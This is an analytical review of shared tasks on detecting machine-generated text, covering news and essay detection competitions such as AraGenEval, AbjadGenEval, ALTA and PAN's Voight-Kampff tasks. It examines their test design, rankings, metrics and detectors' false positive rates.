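Six models wrote a counterpart to each text from its title alone: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For news, the prompt set a length and assigned one of four roles, such as a friendly journalist or an opinion writer. For abstracts, the organisers used two prompts, both asking for about 250 words.

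They then split each collection at random into 10,000 training texts, 2,000 development texts and 2,000 test texts. They didn't reserve any generator, outlet or field for the test set. They also don't mention keeping each human article in the same set as its machine counterpart.

Forty-six teams registered and four submitted results.

| System | F1, news | F1, abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Zain and colleagues: fine-tuned RoBERTa | 100% | 100% |
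| IntegrityAI: ELECTRA with four style measures | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Hamada Nayel: word counts with a support vector machine | 99.0% | Not reported |
| Baseline: character counts | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Baseline: word counts | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Baseline: ARBERTv2 | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| CNLP-NITS-PP: DeBERTa with nine style measures | 89.8% | 100% |

A perfect score here means the winner could recognise other CNN articles and other text from the same six models and prompts. It doesn't prove a false positive rate of zero, even for CNN articles. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of human articles would still classify all 1,000 in the test correctly about one time in 20.

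The baselines suggest that the task was easy. Even ARBERTv2, a language model for Arabic, scored 99.8% on English abstracts. One of the prompts required abstracts to cover background, objective, methodology, key findings and conclusion. Few arXiv authors do this so methodically, so a detector may have needed only to recognise that template. Lamsiyah and colleagues concede that the data may not have been challenging enough to separate the best systems.

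The organisers also published the baselines' results for each class, which few organisers do. On news, the word-count baseline wrongly flagged 0.8% of the human articles and missed 4.9% of the machine-generated ones, while ARBERTv2 wrongly flagged 7.6% and missed 0.5%. A publisher worried about false accusations would much prefer the word-count baseline, although the two F1 scores are only about a point apart.

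### AraGenEval: machine articles that had already fooled a detector

AraGenEval, a shared task at the 2025 ArabicNLP conference, had a subtask on detecting machine-generated Arabic news. *The AraGenEval Shared Task on Arabic Authorship Style Transfer* (Abudalfa, Ezzini and colleagues, 2025) used human articles from Al Jazeera and the Moroccan site Hespress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, generated the machine-written counterparts. Each prompt included a headline, a target length, a journalist's name and a sample paragraph to imitate.

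The training set had 2,400 articles of each kind. The organisers fine-tuned a detector on it and used that detector to choose machine-generated articles for the development and test sets, which had 500 texts each. Whenever the detector flagged a new article, they prompted the generator with that result and requested another version. They kept an article only if the detector classified it as human-written. If no version passed within a fixed number of attempts, they moved on to the next headline.

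The test set therefore contained only machine articles that one detector had already misclassified as human, while the training set contained unfiltered ones. This filtering is a kind of obfuscation, and scores were much lower than at M-DAIGT. The organisers ranked 16 entries by F1 on the machine class. Because the data was balanced, readers can calculate the false positive and false negative rates from F1 and accuracy.

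| Entry | F1 | Accuracy | Human articles flagged | Machine articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSA, first | 0.864 | 86.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Deleted account, second | 0.807 | 78.6% | 32% | 11% |
| MISSION, third | 0.804 | 78.6% | 31% | 12% |
| ANLPers, sixth | 0.762 | 78.6% | 11% | 32% |
| Jenin, 11th | 0.685 | 55.2% | 87% | 3% |
| CIOL, 13th | 0.657 | 70.4% | 16% | 43% |

The winning system, LMSA, took a majority vote among Fanar and AraBERT, both made for Arabic, and the multilingual XLM-R. Below first place, the ranking favoured systems that readily flagged articles as machine-generated. ANLPers was as accurate as the teams in second and third place and wrongly flagged about a third as many human articles as they did, but it finished sixth. Jenin flagged nearly nine in ten human articles and still finished ahead of CIOL.

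### AbjadGenEval: Arabic again, and Urdu

AraGenEval's successor, AbjadGenEval, ran at EACL 2026, a European conference on language processing, and added Urdu. An abjad is a script that mainly writes consonants, as the Arabic script does. The task page, AbjadNLP's *AbjadGenEval*, also announced a Persian track and a combined track for all three languages. Ezzini, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *AbjadGenEval*, report results for neither track, only for Arabic and Urdu, and list Persian among the languages for future editions without explaining the change. The previous competition had also covered less than announced. ArabicNLP's *AraGenEval* listed human texts from literature as well as news, but the detection data was all news.

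The Arabic human articles again came from outlets such as Al Jazeera and Hespress. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the generators, and the organisers again used a detector to send back articles that were too easy to recognise. For Urdu, they collected about 6,000 BBC Urdu articles from 2019 to 2021, all by Pakistani reporters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote new articles in the style of particular reporters, and the organisers used other language models to filter out the obvious ones. This left 1,826 human and 1,826 machine-generated articles.

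Twenty teams registered for the Arabic track, which received 12 valid entries, though Ezzini and colleagues count all 20 as participants. Ten teams took part in the Urdu track, but the published ranking lists seven.

| Entry | F1 | Accuracy | Human articles flagged | Machine articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic: HCMUS_TheFangs, first | 0.927 | 93.0% | 3% | 11% |
| Arabic: chisboizhoigay, second | 0.901 | 90.5% | 5% | 14% |
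| Arabic: LoRAD, third | 0.887 | 88.5% | 13% | 10% |
| Arabic: REGLAT, fifth | 0.763 | 69.5% | 59% | 2% |
| Arabic: HCMUS_RepeatedGame, ninth | 0.667 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Arabic: Kashif-AI, tenth | 0.663 | 70.5% | 17% | 42% |
| Urdu: LoRAD, first | 0.888 | 88.8% | 12% | 11% |
| Urdu: saeedanabtawi, fifth | 0.878 | 87.8% | 13% | 12% |

The organisers name macro-F1 as the main measure, but the published scores are again F1 for the machine class. The ninth-placed Arabic entry labelled every article as machine-generated. That would give it a macro-F1 of 0.33, yet it finished above a system with 70.5% accuracy. Every Arabic score is consistent with a test set of 100 human and 100 machine-generated articles. If the test set was that size, only five articles separated the first two teams.

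Ezzini and colleagues attribute the lower top score in Urdu to factors such as limited training resources. Results from the teams that entered both tracks give little support to this explanation. LoRAD, which used XLM-R for both, scored almost the same in each language. Nawaz, Rashid and colleagues report 0.75 in Arabic and 0.86 in Urdu in *AyahVerse at AbjadGenEval Shared Task*. The Urdu scores were much closer together than the Arabic ones, ranging from 0.84 to 0.89, possibly because all the Urdu articles had been through the same filter, which made the training and test texts alike. A support vector machine with character counts and four style measures came within a point of the Urdu winner.

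The Arabic winner fine-tuned DeBERTa v3 and combined information from several of its layers and from all the tokens in an article. The organisers call the model multilingual, but the version they list was trained mainly on English. Its success, like that of the Arabic baseline at M-DAIGT, suggests that some of the clues are in surface features such as punctuation. Nawaz and colleagues tested both raw and normalised text to separate such clues from content.

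### Why validation scores collapsed and extra data didn't help

The organisers report "significant challenges in cross-domain generalization", though every test article was news. They describe a gap between the labelled articles that teams had and the hidden test. Emad Eldin (2026) measured this gap for two Arabic language models in *Kashif-AI at AbjadGenEval Shared Task*. Each model was trained once on the 4,800 official articles and once on those articles plus 41,940 additional texts, many of them scientific abstracts. The error rates below are again calculated from F1 and accuracy.

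| Model and training data | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Human articles flagged | Machine articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMeLBERT, official data | 99.5% | 70.5% | 17% | 42% |
| CAMeLBERT, with extra texts | 99.7% | 57.0% | 41% | 45% |
| MARBERT, official data | 99.2% | 65.0% | 30% | 40% |
| MARBERT, with extra texts | 99.8% | 57.0% | 61% | 25% |

Emad Eldin blames the class balance of the extra texts, 79% of which were machine-generated, and quirks of that collection that the news articles didn't share. The error rates support both explanations. MARBERT caught more machine articles but also flagged twice as many human ones, as expected if it had learned to label more texts as machine-generated. CAMeLBERT flagged more human articles without catching any more machine ones, so the extra texts also made it worse at distinguishing human from machine articles.

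Selecting hard machine articles for the test would explain why CAMeLBERT, trained on the official data, missed 42% of them. But it also wrongly flagged 17% of the human articles in the test, compared with at most about 1% of those in the validation set, so the human articles in the test must have differed from those in training too.

AraGenEval's article counts offer a possible explanation. Its organisers gathered 2,900 human articles and kept 2,400 for training after "filtering and qualitative analysis". The remaining 500 are exactly the number of human articles needed for the balanced development and test sets. If the organisers used the rejected articles in those sets, the human half of the test set was also unusual. AbjadGenEval's official Arabic training set has the same size and balance as AraGenEval's, so the organisers may have reused AraGenEval's set.

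### ALTA: from whole texts to single sentences

The Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) ran two competitions in English. *Overview of the 2023 ALTA Shared Task* (Molla, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, which only partly covered news. The human texts came from four collections, including news summaries and reference translations from German. GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the machine versions by translating, summarising or paraphrasing. The organisers sampled 18,000 texts for training and 2,000 each for development and testing, without reserving any text source or generator for the test. A RoBERTa baseline reached 97.65% accuracy, which four of the eight teams beat. The winner, OD-21, reached 99.10% with Falcon-7B. Molla and colleagues concluded that detection can be easy in a competition designed this way.

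The 2024 task dropped the assumption that an article has one author. According to Mollá, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task*, GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced some of the sentences in human-written articles, with instructions to preserve their coherence and style. The sentences followed one of four patterns:

- human, then machine
- machine, then human
- human, machine, human
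- machine, human, machine

Reporters could produce similar texts by asking a model to finish a story, write its opening or supply background in the middle. The 3,000 news articles were 100 to 300 tokens long. Teams trained their systems on 1,500 of them and on 14,576 academic texts, tuned them on another 500 news articles and were tested on the remaining 1,000. The test contained no new generator or type of text.

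Systems labelled every sentence as human or machine, and the organisers ranked them by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences labelled correctly, and $p_e$ is the share expected to be right by chance, given how often the system and the true labels use each class. About 62% of the test sentences were machine-generated, so a system that labelled every sentence machine-generated would have an accuracy of 62% but a kappa of zero. For the winning system, $p_e$ was about 0.527, so kappa was (0.972 − 0.527)/(1 − 0.527), or 0.94.

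| System | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dima, first | 0.942 | 97.2% |
| SamNLP, second | 0.925 | 96.4% |
| Baseline: BERT, reading each sentence with its neighbours | 0.846 | 92.9% |
| Adventure Seeker, third | 0.818 | 91.6% |
| ADSN, fourth | 0.696 | 85.5% |
| Baseline: word counts | 0.567 | 79.7% |

The winning system made about 240 errors in 8,652 sentences, so it labelled every sentence correctly in at least three quarters of the articles. *Advancing LLM detection in the ALTA 2024 Shared Task* (Galat, 2024) describes the system, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on the competition's news articles. It classified each sentence separately, although Galat had noticed that human and machine sentences came in blocks. A system that used this pattern might have scored higher here, but it would have been exploiting how the organisers built the articles.

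Galat also measured the effect of adding academic texts, using a simple word-count classifier over 100 runs. The classifier reached a kappa of 0.716 when trained on news alone and 0.703 with an equal number of academic texts added, a difference well within the variation between runs. With all 14,576 academic texts, kappa fell to 0.644. The drop came mainly from the quantity of academic text, which may also have contributed to the problems of teams that added abstracts to Arabic news.

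To test whether rewording could evade the detector, Galat had the original Llama model reword the machine-written sentences up to twice. The detector's kappa fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. However, the reworded sentences were still entirely machine-written, and a person's edits might have had a larger effect.

This competition left out two situations that an editor would face. Every article contained some machine text, so the results don't show how often the system would wrongly flag sentences in a story that a reporter wrote alone. Each sentence was also written by either a person or a model, whereas a newsroom is likely to use a model to tighten a reporter's own sentences.

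### What these competitions add on news

| | M-DAIGT, news | AraGenEval | AbjadGenEval | ALTA 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles for training | 10,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 in Arabic; 3,652 in Urdu, including the test | 1,500, of mixed authorship |
| News articles in the test | 2,000 | 500 | Probably 200 in Arabic; not stated for Urdu | 1,000 |
| Ranked entries | 4 | 16 | 12 in Arabic; 7 in Urdu | 4 |
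| New in the test | Nothing | Machine articles that fooled a detector | Unexplained differences in Arabic; apparently nothing in Urdu | Nothing |
| Best result | F1 1.000 | F1 0.864 | F1 0.927 in Arabic; 0.888 in Urdu | Kappa 0.942 |

These results make it unlikely that the news genre caused systems' poor results in COLING's multilingual task. Urdu offers the closest comparison. All of COLING's Urdu test texts were news, and teams had 3,761 Urdu training texts, slightly more than AbjadGenEval's entire Urdu collection. COLING's winner classified 68.7% of the Urdu test texts correctly, compared with 88.8% for AbjadGenEval's winner. The comparison is rough because the generators and outlets differed, but COLING's use of new sources for its test is a more likely cause than the genre or the amount of Urdu training data.

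The rate at which detectors wrongly flag human-written news can also be calculated from the smaller competitions' results, but not from COLING's published scores for news. The winning detectors flagged none of the human articles from CNN, 3% and 12% of those in the two Arabic tests, and 12% of those from BBC Urdu. At 12%, an editor who checked 1,000 human-written articles would have to investigate about 120 of them.

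Even these rates apply only to outlets whose articles the detectors had trained on. CNN supplied all the human-written news at M-DAIGT, and the BBC supplied all the human-written news in Urdu, so a detector could succeed partly by learning one newsroom's house style. This was easier because the generators were mostly given headlines or topics, whereas those at PAN in 2024 were given notes on the original story. The organisers of the Arabic tasks could have used data they already had to test whether detectors relied on house style, by training them on Al Jazeera articles and testing them on Hespress articles.

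## PAN's Voight-Kampff tasks, 2024 to 2026

PAN has run a detection task every year since 2024. It calls the task Voight-Kampff, after the machine that identifies artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. PAN's own collection contained only news articles in the first edition, and the second added essays and fiction.

### Sealed software and a partner lab

PAN runs the teams' software itself, so teams never see the test texts and can't adjust a threshold after looking at them, as SemEval's teams could have done. This setup also exposed bugs in 2024, when three detectors crashed on very short texts because their code required a minimum length. The organisers filled in the missing scores with the average of the other systems' scores.

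Some of the test texts come from the partner lab, ELOQUENT. Its participants receive summaries of human texts, use language models to write new texts from them, and submit the results. PAN's organisers add their own alterations, including automatic rewording.

The ranking gives equal weight to each part of the test set, which had 70 parts in 2024 and 11 in 2025. In 2024 the organisers also subtracted half a standard deviation from each system's average score, which favoured systems with similar scores on every part.

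### 2024: picking the human article from a pair

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) set out seven versions of the detection problem in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* and began with the easiest. Each system received one text by a person and one by a language model, usually news articles, and had to pick the person's. This format needs no threshold, because a detector is right whenever it scores the machine text higher, even if both scores are high. The results are therefore closer to a ROC-AUC than to an accuracy, and they do not include a false positive rate.

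Teams trained on 1,087 human articles and their machine counterparts, and the organisers kept another 272 for the test. The organisers' length-only detector averaged 0.60 on the unaltered pairs, so length alone was little help in telling human from machine text.

Thirty teams took part. On the unaltered pairs, eight scored at least 0.95, and Tavan and Najafi won with 0.995. Their system averaged the decisions of Binoculars and two fine-tuned language models, Mistral and Llama 2. A third of the teams scored below 0.73.

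Altered texts changed the ranking below first place. Tavan and Najafi still led across all 70 parts, with a score of 0.924. Lorenz and colleagues rose from ninth to third with a support vector machine that used only 1,000 word-count features. Valdez-Valenzuela and Gómez-Adorno fell from second to 14th, although part of their score was an estimate because their system was one of the three that crashed. Texts of 35 words were the hardest for the systems overall.

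Most systems also struggled when the machine article was in German, but Lorenz and colleagues' detector was almost perfect despite its English vocabulary. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that it had learned more about human text than about machine text. The pair format probably helped too, because the human article was still in English. A detector that found signs of human writing there could choose correctly without being able to judge the German article.

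Detectors had little trouble that year with ELOQUENT's texts, which ranged from encyclopedia entries to recipes. The ten best averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on each of the five sets.

### 2025: one text at a time

For the second edition, the organisers moved to the hardest of their seven versions of the task, in which a system sees a single text and decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its human texts from 927 nineteenth-century English novels, the 2024 news articles and two older essay collections. Volunteers had written the essays for research on disguised writing. Some described their neighbourhood in their normal style, while others tried to hide their style.

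Fourteen language models wrote the machine texts from summaries. For essays, the summaries also included notes on the distinctive features of the author's style, which the models had to follow. Teams received 23,707 texts for training and could add outside data. The test set had about 5,400 texts, 70% of them machine-generated.

| System | Mean score | ROC-AUC | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
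|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko, first of 24 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Valdez-Valenzuela, second | 0.929 | 0.939 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, third | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| Baseline: word counts | 0.922 | 0.963 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, 21st | 0.870 | 0.864 | 100% | 0% |
| Baseline: Binoculars | 0.863 | 0.827 | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Liang and colleagues, last | 0.751 | 0.734 | 15.7% | 29.8% |

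These are corrected scores. The organisers had first published much lower ones for every system because of a calculation error in the ELOQUENT part.

The winner was six points ahead of the rest of the field, which barely improved on the word-count baseline. The organisers say eight teams beat the baseline, but the eighth, hello-world, has exactly the same figures on every measure, so it had probably submitted the baseline program. The baseline's ROC-AUC was higher than every team's except the winner's. The baseline separated human from machine texts well but flagged one human text in ten as machine-generated, so a stricter threshold might have put it in second place.

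Fewer systems used perplexity after the first edition. Eleven of the 30 systems used it in 2024, but only three of the 21 that teams described in 2025 did. Advacheck, which had won COLING's English track, came fifth with a similar DeBERTa model. The model had extra outputs that identified a text's genre and the family of its generator.

### The winner's choice of model

Macko belonged to the KInIT team that had come third in SemEval's multilingual track. The winning detector is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Macko trained it with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory, and replaced characters with look-alikes in some training texts to teach the detector to handle such changes.

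More unusually, Macko kept the trained version that did best on 2,000 texts in seven languages, sampled from 18 other detection datasets. PAN's validation texts came from the same generators and collections as the training texts, so a high score on them was little evidence of how a detector would do on unfamiliar material. Macko had seen at SemEval how poorly development scores can predict test results, and AuTexTification's winner had also validated on unfamiliar topics.

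Bevendorff and colleagues credit the win to the altered training texts and the outside validation data. That is plausible, but they don't report what the same model would have scored without either. Size may also have helped. Marchitan and colleagues tried fine-tuning models with up to eight billion parameters and finished tenth with 0.916, which suggests that size alone was not enough. But that score may belong to their other system, which combined several simple classifiers.

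The winner also scored well on all 11 parts of the test, while most systems managed only 0.7 to 0.8 on the ELOQUENT texts.

### Altered texts and disguised authors

Five teams at ELOQUENT submitted ten sets of machine-generated texts. On average, PAN's detectors missed 8% of the texts in the easiest set and 63% in the hardest, so ELOQUENT's participants had improved a great deal since 2024.

Among the organisers' own alterations, automatic rewording was the most effective at evading detection. Even the winning system missed 42% of the reworded texts, although no other alteration affected it. The rewording tool often produced nonsense or long runs of spaces and punctuation, so few people would have used its output. Some instructions to write in a very different style also lowered detection rates without damaging the text in this way. These instructions worked better against the ten best systems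 than against all systems taken together, which the organisers take as a sign of overfitting.

The detectors' false positive rates were no higher on the 72 essays by people who had disguised their style than on ordinary essays. The organisers point out that these writers had tried to hide their personal habits rather than write like a machine.

The detectors' average false positive rate on ELOQUENT's 22 human texts was 15%. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of these errors to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, and write that every detector judged the other 20 correctly. Neither statement can be right, because two texts out of 22 could produce a rate of at most 9%, and one detector flagged every human text in the test. The treaty excerpt still shows that detectors can mistake formal, formulaic prose for machine-generated text.

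### Why o1 was not hard to detect

The organisers kept all texts by OpenAI's models o1 and o1-mini out of the training data and expected o1 to cause problems for detectors. In an earlier paper, *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (2025), several of them had found that o1's texts were much harder to detect if the detector had trained only on other models. The paper also compared treating detection as attribution, which picks a text's author from a known list, with treating it as verification, which determines whether one particular author wrote the text.

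The 300 texts by o1 were not particularly hard to detect in the competition. Its essays and fiction were the two easiest of the 11 parts for participants overall. Even the word-count baseline, the same detector the organisers had used in the earlier experiments, did well on them.

Bevendorff and colleagues give two possible reasons: the training data included texts by GPT-4.5, and 300 texts may be too few. The sample size is the weaker explanation, because if a detector catches 90% of 300 texts, the margin of error is only about three or four points, so a large drop would still be visible. A related model in the training data is more likely to have made the difference, as it did when Rosati removed one version of GPT-2 from SynSciPass. The generators also included o3-mini, a later model in the same series as o1, and the organisers don't list it among those they held back. The result therefore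 shows that detectors can handle a new model from a familiar family, but it doesn't show how they would do on one from an unfamiliar family.

### The detector that flagged every human text

Huang and colleagues' system labelled all of the roughly 1,600 human texts in the 2025 test as machine-generated. It still averaged 0.870 and finished ahead of Binoculars, which classified about three quarters of the human texts correctly. This result is mostly due to the mix of texts in the test.

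| Part of the test | Human texts | Machine texts | Accuracy if every text is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 957 | 880 | 48% |
| News | 272 | 273 | 50% |
| Essays, first collection | 140 | 559 | 80% |
| Essays, second collection | 128 | 504 | 80% |
| Altered essays, first collection | 45 | 300 | 87% |
| Altered essays, second collection | 27 | 600 | 96% |
| ELOQUENT | 22 | 285 | 93% |
| Four parts with o1 texts or altered fiction | 0 | 400 in total | 100% |

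The average of the last column, counting each of the four machine-only parts separately, is 84.8%. This strategy should therefore earn a C@1 of 0.848, which is exactly what the system scored. The equal weighting makes the problem worse because the 957 human texts in the fiction part count for no more than the 27 in the smallest essay part, and false alarms are impossible in the four parts without human texts.

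The system that flags everything scored even higher on F1, at 0.906, because its recall is perfect. The organisers set precision to 1 in the four machine-only parts, so its F1 was also perfect there.

ROC-AUC is the only measure on which a system that gave every text the same answer would have done badly, scoring 0.5. Huang and colleagues' system reached 0.864 because it usually gave machine texts higher scores than human ones. All its scores were above PAN's fixed threshold of 0.5, but with a higher threshold it would have been a reasonable detector.

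A program that gave every text a score of 1 would have averaged 0.83, level with the team in 23rd place and well ahead of the team in last place, whose system wrongly flagged only 16% of the human texts as machine-generated. The organisers published each system's false positive rate beside the ranking, but the rate did not affect a system's position.

### Six degrees of collaboration

The second subtask in 2025 covered texts that a person and a model had both contributed to. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) describes the aim as classifying how much the model had assisted. PAN defined six categories by who was responsible for the text, whereas SemEval participants had only had to find where a model took over from a person.

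| Category | Training texts | Test texts | Winner's recall | Baseline's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 75,270 | 34,509 | 62.7% | 42.8% |
| Written by a person, polished by a model | 95,398 | 43,154 | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Written by a model, then reworded by a model to seem human | 91,232 | 25,234 | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| Begun by a person, continued by a model | 10,740 | 22,802 | 73.5% | 14.7% |
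| Deeply mixed | 14,910 | 12,500 | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| Written by a model, edited by a person | 1,368 | 2,557 | 2.4% | 2.9% |

The subtask had no category for unedited machine-written text, so it doesn't measure how often a system would mistake such text for collaborative writing.

The organisers ranked 22 teams by macro-recall, the average of the six recall figures. Guessing would score about 17%. In this subtask, teams uploaded answers instead of software, had about a week with the test texts and could not use outside data. Macko won again with 64.46%, this time using the smaller Qwen3-4B. Bohan Li followed with 61.72% and Advacheck with 60.16%. Four teams submitted files that matched answers to the wrong texts. With its answers matched correctly, the team lza would have come third instead of 18th.

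The baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, fell from a macro-recall of 68.67% on the development set to 48.32% on the test set. Its accuracy hardly moved, from 56.7% to 57.1%, because the mix of categories differed between the two sets. Texts begun by a person and continued by a model made up half of the development set but only 16% of the test set. Most of the winner's lead came from this category, in which it recognised 74% of the texts and the baseline 15%.

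#### Confusing one category with another

The organisers published the winning system's answers for each category. It labelled 33% of the purely human texts as polished by a model, but only 4% as partly or wholly written by one. A school that allows polishing would care mainly about the 4%.

Part of the confusion between human and polished text was unavoidable. About a quarter of the polished test texts came from APT-Eval, a collection in which some texts labelled polished differ from the human original in only 1% of the words. APT-Eval's 11,389 texts derive from just 300 human ones, and the training data included other polished versions of texts from the same source.

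The winner did far worse on text that a model wrote and a person then edited, identifying only 61 of 2,557 such texts. It labelled 39% of them as human writing polished by a model and 17% as entirely human, so it attributed more than half of the original drafts to a person. This is the most serious mistake the system could make for anyone who has to decide who is responsible for a text. One explanation is that this category made up fewer than 0.5% of the training examples.

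The high recall on deeply mixed texts is limited evidence that systems can detect such texts from other sources, because every one in the test came from ALTA's 2024 data. A system could succeed by recognising how ALTA's organisers had combined human and machine sentences. The training data also contained student essays in which a model had filled in missing passages, and these may closely resemble the essays in ALTA's data.

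#### Learners' essays, peer reviews and everyday writing

The organisers created several new collections for the test. One started from 5,843 essays in ICNALE, a corpus of English writing by college students in ten Asian countries and regions, with some writing by native speakers for comparison. Five recent models then polished, continued or imitated essays like these. The winner correctly labelled 81% of the resulting 10,123 texts, and the baseline 64%.

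The winner made about 1,900 errors on this collection, so it can have mislabelled at most a third of the human essays. The organisers do not report the actual share or compare learners with native speakers, although the corpus covers several levels of proficiency. Such a comparison would have shown whether a detector can distinguish polishing from fluent writing.

The winner scored 96.9% on the collection of peer reviews built from the NLPeer dataset, but only 53.4% on the one built from PeerSum. The PeerSum score does not fit Bevendorff and colleagues' conclusion that systems generalise best in formal settings such as education and peer review. The NLPeer collection contained only polished human reviews and reworded machine ones, so a detector could not lose points there by mislabelling a purely human review.

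The most realistic collection was the hardest, and no team labelled more than 48% of its texts correctly. It contains 1,115 emails, reports, rebuttals and other texts from the organisers' daily work, which they drafted themselves, had GPT-4o polish and then edited again. The categories partly explain the low scores. The organisers list only three for this collection: human, polished, and machine-written then human-edited. The final versions therefore evidently belong to the last group, although a person wrote the first drafts, and a detector that recognised this would have lost points.

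### 2026: last year's winner as a baseline

In 2026, PAN's detection task went back to classifying texts only as written by a human or a machine. Bevendorff and colleagues dropped the collaboration subtask and announced a separate task on watermarks, hidden marks that let software confirm where a text came from. The generators in the detection task had to imitate a specific human author. PAN told teams to expect new models and unknown alterations in the test, but no new domains.

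The word-count baseline scored 0.978 on the validation data, ahead of Binoculars at 0.877, but these scores were a poor guide to the test results. The validation set was evidently the one from 2025, and the same baseline had already dropped to 0.922 on that year's test. The organisers also say that the baseline's 1,000 features came from the validation set, which probably raised its score there.

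*Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reprints the leaderboard, which includes the 2025 winner but not the word-count baseline. PAN could run the 2025 winner on the new texts because teams submit software. The leaderboard also includes a "zero-knowledge" baseline whose scores match those of a program that flags every text. That baseline's C@1 was 0.749, so about three quarters of the test texts must have been machine-generated.

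The leaderboard gives no false positive rates, but its other columns make it possible to estimate them. F1 and F0.5u combine the same precision and recall with different weights:

$$\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R}=\frac{2}{F_1},\qquad \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{4R}=\frac{5}{4F_{0.5}}$$

If a system left few texts undecided, we can solve for its precision $P$ and recall $R$, then use them with the share of machine texts to calculate both error rates. The accuracy calculated from these rates closely matches the published C@1 for each system below.

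| System | Mean score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspiciously-coherent, first | 0.975 | 5% | 3% |
| DACTYL, second | 0.974 | 11% | 1.5% |
| Baseline: 2025 winner | 0.968 | Under 1% | 7% |
| ydong, fifth | 0.911 | 42% | 1% |
| writerslogic-inc, seventh | 0.887 | 31% | 9% |
| Baseline: flag everything | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |

The top two systems overtook the 2025 winner by catching more machine-generated texts, but they also wrongly flagged many more human ones. The 2025 winner would therefore be the better choice for a school or a journal. The ranking did not reflect this because only a quarter of the test texts were human and the measures favoured systems that readily flagged texts as machine-generated.

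Readers can at least compare the systems with the flag-everything baseline. Three of the 13 teams on Thorat's list had the same F1 and F0.5u as that baseline and a nearly identical C@1, so they too must have flagged every text or nearly every one. Two of the three still finished above it because the scores they assigned ranked texts better than chance.

#### Calibration and the new test

DACTYL is Thorat's own entry. A detector with only four million parameters had reached a ROC-AUC of 0.967 on RAID's test set, which led Thorat to suspect that such datasets contain superficial clues. To filter them, Thorat trained five very small detectors, each on a different dataset, and used each to score every candidate text several times with slightly varied weights. The spread of the scores indicates a detector's confidence. Thorat kept a text if at least three detectors accepted it and no more than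 one misclassified it with high confidence, which left about 1.17 million texts for training.

The submitted system is a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, with a calibration step that adjusts its scores using about 26,000 texts from 13 collections. Calibration raised the mean score on the 2026 test from 0.960 to 0.974, while ROC-AUC went from 0.994 to 0.993. The model separated human from machine texts no better than before, so the gain came from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5. On ELOQUENT's texts, which PAN scored separately, calibration lowered the mean from 0.920 to 0.911.

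Thorat's results on both years' tests suggest that the 2026 test was not harder for every system. The calibrated ModernBERT averaged 0.949 on the 2025 test and 0.974 on the 2026 test, while Thorat's fine-tuned DeBERTa v3 fell from 0.977 to 0.882. As at SemEval, most of the drop came from a threshold that no longer fitted. DeBERTa's ROC-AUC on the 2026 test was still 0.989, but by the calculation above it missed about 27% of the machine texts while flagging almost no human ones.

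The seventh-placed system also scored lower in 2026. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports a score of 0.979 on the 2025 test. The comparable figure for 2026 appears to be the system's ROC-AUC of 0.891, and its mean over all five measures was 0.887. The system combines DeBERTa, word and character counts, and 44 style features. Condrey excluded any feature tied to a particular generator or genre.

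That decision followed from another PAN task, on identifying who wrote the reasoning behind a solution. All the training texts were about mathematics, but 84% of the test was about other subjects. A heading typical of one generator appeared in 94% of the training texts and in none of the test texts. Condrey's first classifier scored 0.97 in validation and 0.69 on the test. Condrey calls this the validation illusion. If the validation texts resemble the training texts, choosing the version with the best validation score favours versions that rely on the very clues missing from the test.

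The Voight-Kampff result gives only weak support to Condrey's remedy. Condrey takes the similar scores on all five evaluation metrics, from 0.85 to 0.90, to confirm that the style measures work across genres. But the system apparently flagged about 31% of human texts despite those scores. All 11 configurations Condrey submitted used the style measures, so there is no version without them to compare.

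## How test design changed what the competitions concluded

The best scores in these competitions range from 0.71 to 1.00, and much of that spread comes from what the organisers put in the tests. The table gives the strongest baseline and the best result for each ranking in which systems had to distinguish human from machine text. A dash means no comparable baseline is available.

| Competition | Texts in the test | Languages | New in the test | Measure | Baseline | Best |
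|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGPap22, 2022 | Scientific excerpts | English | Nothing | F1 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| RuATD, 2022 | Short texts of six types | Russian | Nothing | Accuracy | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| AuTexTification, 2023 | Reviews, news | English | Text types | Macro-F1 | 0.658 | 0.809 |
| AuTexTification, 2023 | Reviews, news | Spanish | Text types | Macro-F1 | 0.685 | 0.708 |
| ALTA, 2023 | Mixed, partly news | English | Nothing | Accuracy | 0.977 | 0.991 |
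| Kaggle, 2023–24 | School essays | English | Questions; undisclosed generators | ROC-AUC | – | 0.96 (eighth place) |
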